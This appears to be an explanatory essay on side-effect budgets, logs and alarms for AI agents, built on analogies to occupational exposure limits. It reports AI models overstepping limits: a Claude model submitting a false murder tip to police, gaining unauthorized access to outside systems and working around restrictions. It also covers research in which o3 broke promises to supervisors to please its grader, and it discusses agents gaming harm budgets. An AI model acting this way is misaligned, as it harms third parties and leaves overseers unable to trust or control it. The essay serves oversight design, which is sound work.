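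A survey of current staff can underestimate harm when the people affected have left. Suppose 1,000 welders start work at a factory. Over five years 200 develop a tremor, 150 of them leave because of it, and everyone else stays. The survey will find a tremor in 50 of 850 people, or 6%, when the true figure is 20% of those who started. Adjusting for length of employment may not help, because exposure affects who stays. The statistician James Robins developed a method for this problem in 1986, but it requires a history of each worker's exposure and health over time. The simplest protection is to follow everyone who started, including those who left.

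Data from active AI customers have the same weakness. If an agent seriously damages files at 100 of 1,000 companies and 60 of those 100 cancel their subscriptions, a developer that counts only the remaining customers will find a rate of 40 in 940, or 4.3%, instead of 10%.

For chatbots, the bias could work in either direction. People who feel worse may stop using an assistant, which would make it look safer, while people who become dependent on it stay and may make it look more harmful. Researchers cannot separate these groups by surveying current users. Following the same people over time helps only if researchers can find most of them again, and Zhang and colleagues reached well under half of their Character.AI users a second time.

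### Logs and alarms for agents

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a radiation badge is a log of every write. For the log to be useful for a budget, each entry should record the time, the agent, the person it was working for, what it changed and what was there before. A program outside the agent has to keep the log, because an agent's own account of its mistakes is unreliable.

Alarms can work on single actions or on totals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the first kind, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of alarm suits actions that are dangerous by themselves, but not harm that adds up over many actions.

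Alarms on totals can also detect small changes in behaviour. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each of which makes an unauthorized change about once every ten days, for unrelated reasons. The daily total is about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If an update raises each agent's rate by half, the total rises to about 150. An alarm set at 130 would go off by chance less than once a year and would catch the update on its first day more than nine times in ten. Monitoring a single agent would take about 1,000 days to produce the same amount of evidence. If the agents often fail together, the total varies more and the alarm has to be set higher.

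### A new name without a new budget

A worker has one body, so it is clear whose record a dose belongs in. Side effects are harder to assign to an agent, which can run as many copies, start other agents to help it, or use a person's account. The agent that deleted 200 workloads was using an engineer's credentials, so a log sorted by credentials would have listed the deletions under the engineer's name.

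The system that runs the agents should therefore assign their identities. It can issue each agent a temporary credential tied to its operator and task, and count any helper's actions against the allowance of the agent that started it. If an agent with an allowance of 20 deletions starts nine helpers, all ten share those 20 deletions instead of having 200 between them. An agent with no recognized history should get a small allowance or none, like the radiation worker with missing records.

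Dose records follow workers because the harm builds up in their bodies, but an AI agent's side effects build up in the systems it changes, such as a folder or a customer's accounts. If agents from three suppliers each damage 20 files in the same folder, each agent's record looks acceptable even though the folder has 60 damaged files. Valuable systems therefore need their own running totals of damage from all agents.

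### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

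According to the police department's timeline in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Anthropic's report says it told them on October 8. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains. Nobody had a reason to complain, so an operator who relied on complaints would have recorded no side effect.

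A budget would have helped only if the tip counted against it. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A program that checked actions against these prohibitions might have let the tip through, but one that used a list of permitted writes, as SABENCH does, would have flagged it.

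The delay matters for frequent harms too. Under a cap of 20 deletions an hour, an agent could delete 34,560 files in 72 days.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact", but it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also says its new tools blocked all the described cases in testing. This is encouraging, although tools built after an incident should be expected to catch it.

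### Records that nobody searched

An earlier investigation shows that a complete record is not enough, because a search can miss part of it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth case, from January.

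The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The situation resembles that of an employer who gives radiation badges only to workers in the radiation area and then discovers a leak next door. The missed case had been in the records for months, but the search did not include it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A company can therefore search far more records than any team of human reviewers could. But the result depends on what the first scan selects and what the reviewing model classifies as harm. Anthropic discovered the police tip 19 days after publishing these results. A search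 for severe security incidents could easily have missed it, because a false tip involves no break-in.

### When the source of harm responds to the limit

Manganese has the same effect on the brain whatever limit a regulator sets, but an AI system can change in response to its budget, because developers train and select systems partly by their scores. If the budget is part of the score, training and selection favour systems that do little of the harm the budget counts, and some of those may do more of the kinds it leaves out.

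Suppose an operator tests three versions of an agent on 100 tasks and deploys the one that completes the most:

| Version | Tasks completed | Counted harms | Uncounted harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 14 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 2 |

Without a budget, the operator chooses version A, which causes 16 harms in total. With a cap of 5 counted harms, the operator chooses B, which causes 14. Counted harms fall by 86%, but total harms fall by only 13%. The operator's choice alone is enough to produce this result, even if neither version has information about the budget. A measure that used to track total harm closely may track it poorly once operators use it to choose between versions.

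A model that does know what is scored could make the problem worse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.

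The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on the grader's apparent preferences. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

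Højmark and colleagues' results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to whatever it believes is scored. The researchers did not test side-effect budgets, but they count a monitor during deployment as a kind of grader, so the concern extends to a budget's counter. A model with this tendency would have a reason to limit the harms the budget counts, but that reason wouldn't apply to other harms. o3 is an old model by now, and the results don't give a rate for current systems, which also receive safety training.

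Ordinary testing may not distinguish a model that optimizes for its score from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Staying within budget in a test is therefore weak evidence about harms the test does not count.

Companies can adapt in the same way. If a law limits minors to two hours a day with a companion chatbot, an operator may try to make those two hours more absorbing. Recorded exposure would fall while attachment per hour rose.

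### Employers adapt too

Exposure limits have always had to deal with people who respond to them. The fraud at Fukushima is one example, but a limit can also shift harm from one substance to another without any fraud. In 1997 OSHA tightened its limit on methylene chloride, a solvent used in glue for foam cushions. Some furniture makers switched to glue containing n-propyl bromide, for which OSHA had no limit, and several of their workers developed nerve damage.

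The reply is largely right, and occupational health has useful responses. One is to check for harm as well as exposure. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers used chest X-rays to identify 416 coal miners with the most severe form of black lung disease at three clinics in Virginia, even though most official dust samples had met the limit. Blood tests for lead and hearing tests for noise are similar checks, and they aren't affected by a lead plate over a dosimeter or a badly placed air pump. Inspectors also make unannounced visits and take their own samples.

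For AI agents, people outside the development team could review a random sample of runs for any harm, including kinds that the budget does not count. If they review 200 runs a month and 5% of all runs contain uncounted harm, they should find about ten cases a month. If only one run in 1,000 does, they have an 18% chance of finding any that month. Random reviews are therefore good at detecting a widespread shift in harm but likely to miss rare disasters. Some of these reviews should never feed into training, because the system can adapt to any check that becomes part of its score.

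Removing a hazard is usually better than measuring it, both in factories and for AI. A factory that glues cushions without a toxic solvent doesn't need a limit on that solvent in the air. An agent that cannot send messages outside the company cannot send a false tip, even if nobody counts its messages. Anthropic's decision to disconnect its evaluations from the live internet follows this principle. Such restrictions make some tests less realistic and some useful work impossible.

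AI training still differs from an employer's cheating in speed and visibility. Training can run through millions of variations without anyone having to agree to a dishonest plan. At Fukushima, the executive had to give the order to workers, who could refuse or tell a newspaper. But developers can run experiments on a model that no inspector could run on an employer. For example, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what earned a reward and compared how the copies behaved.
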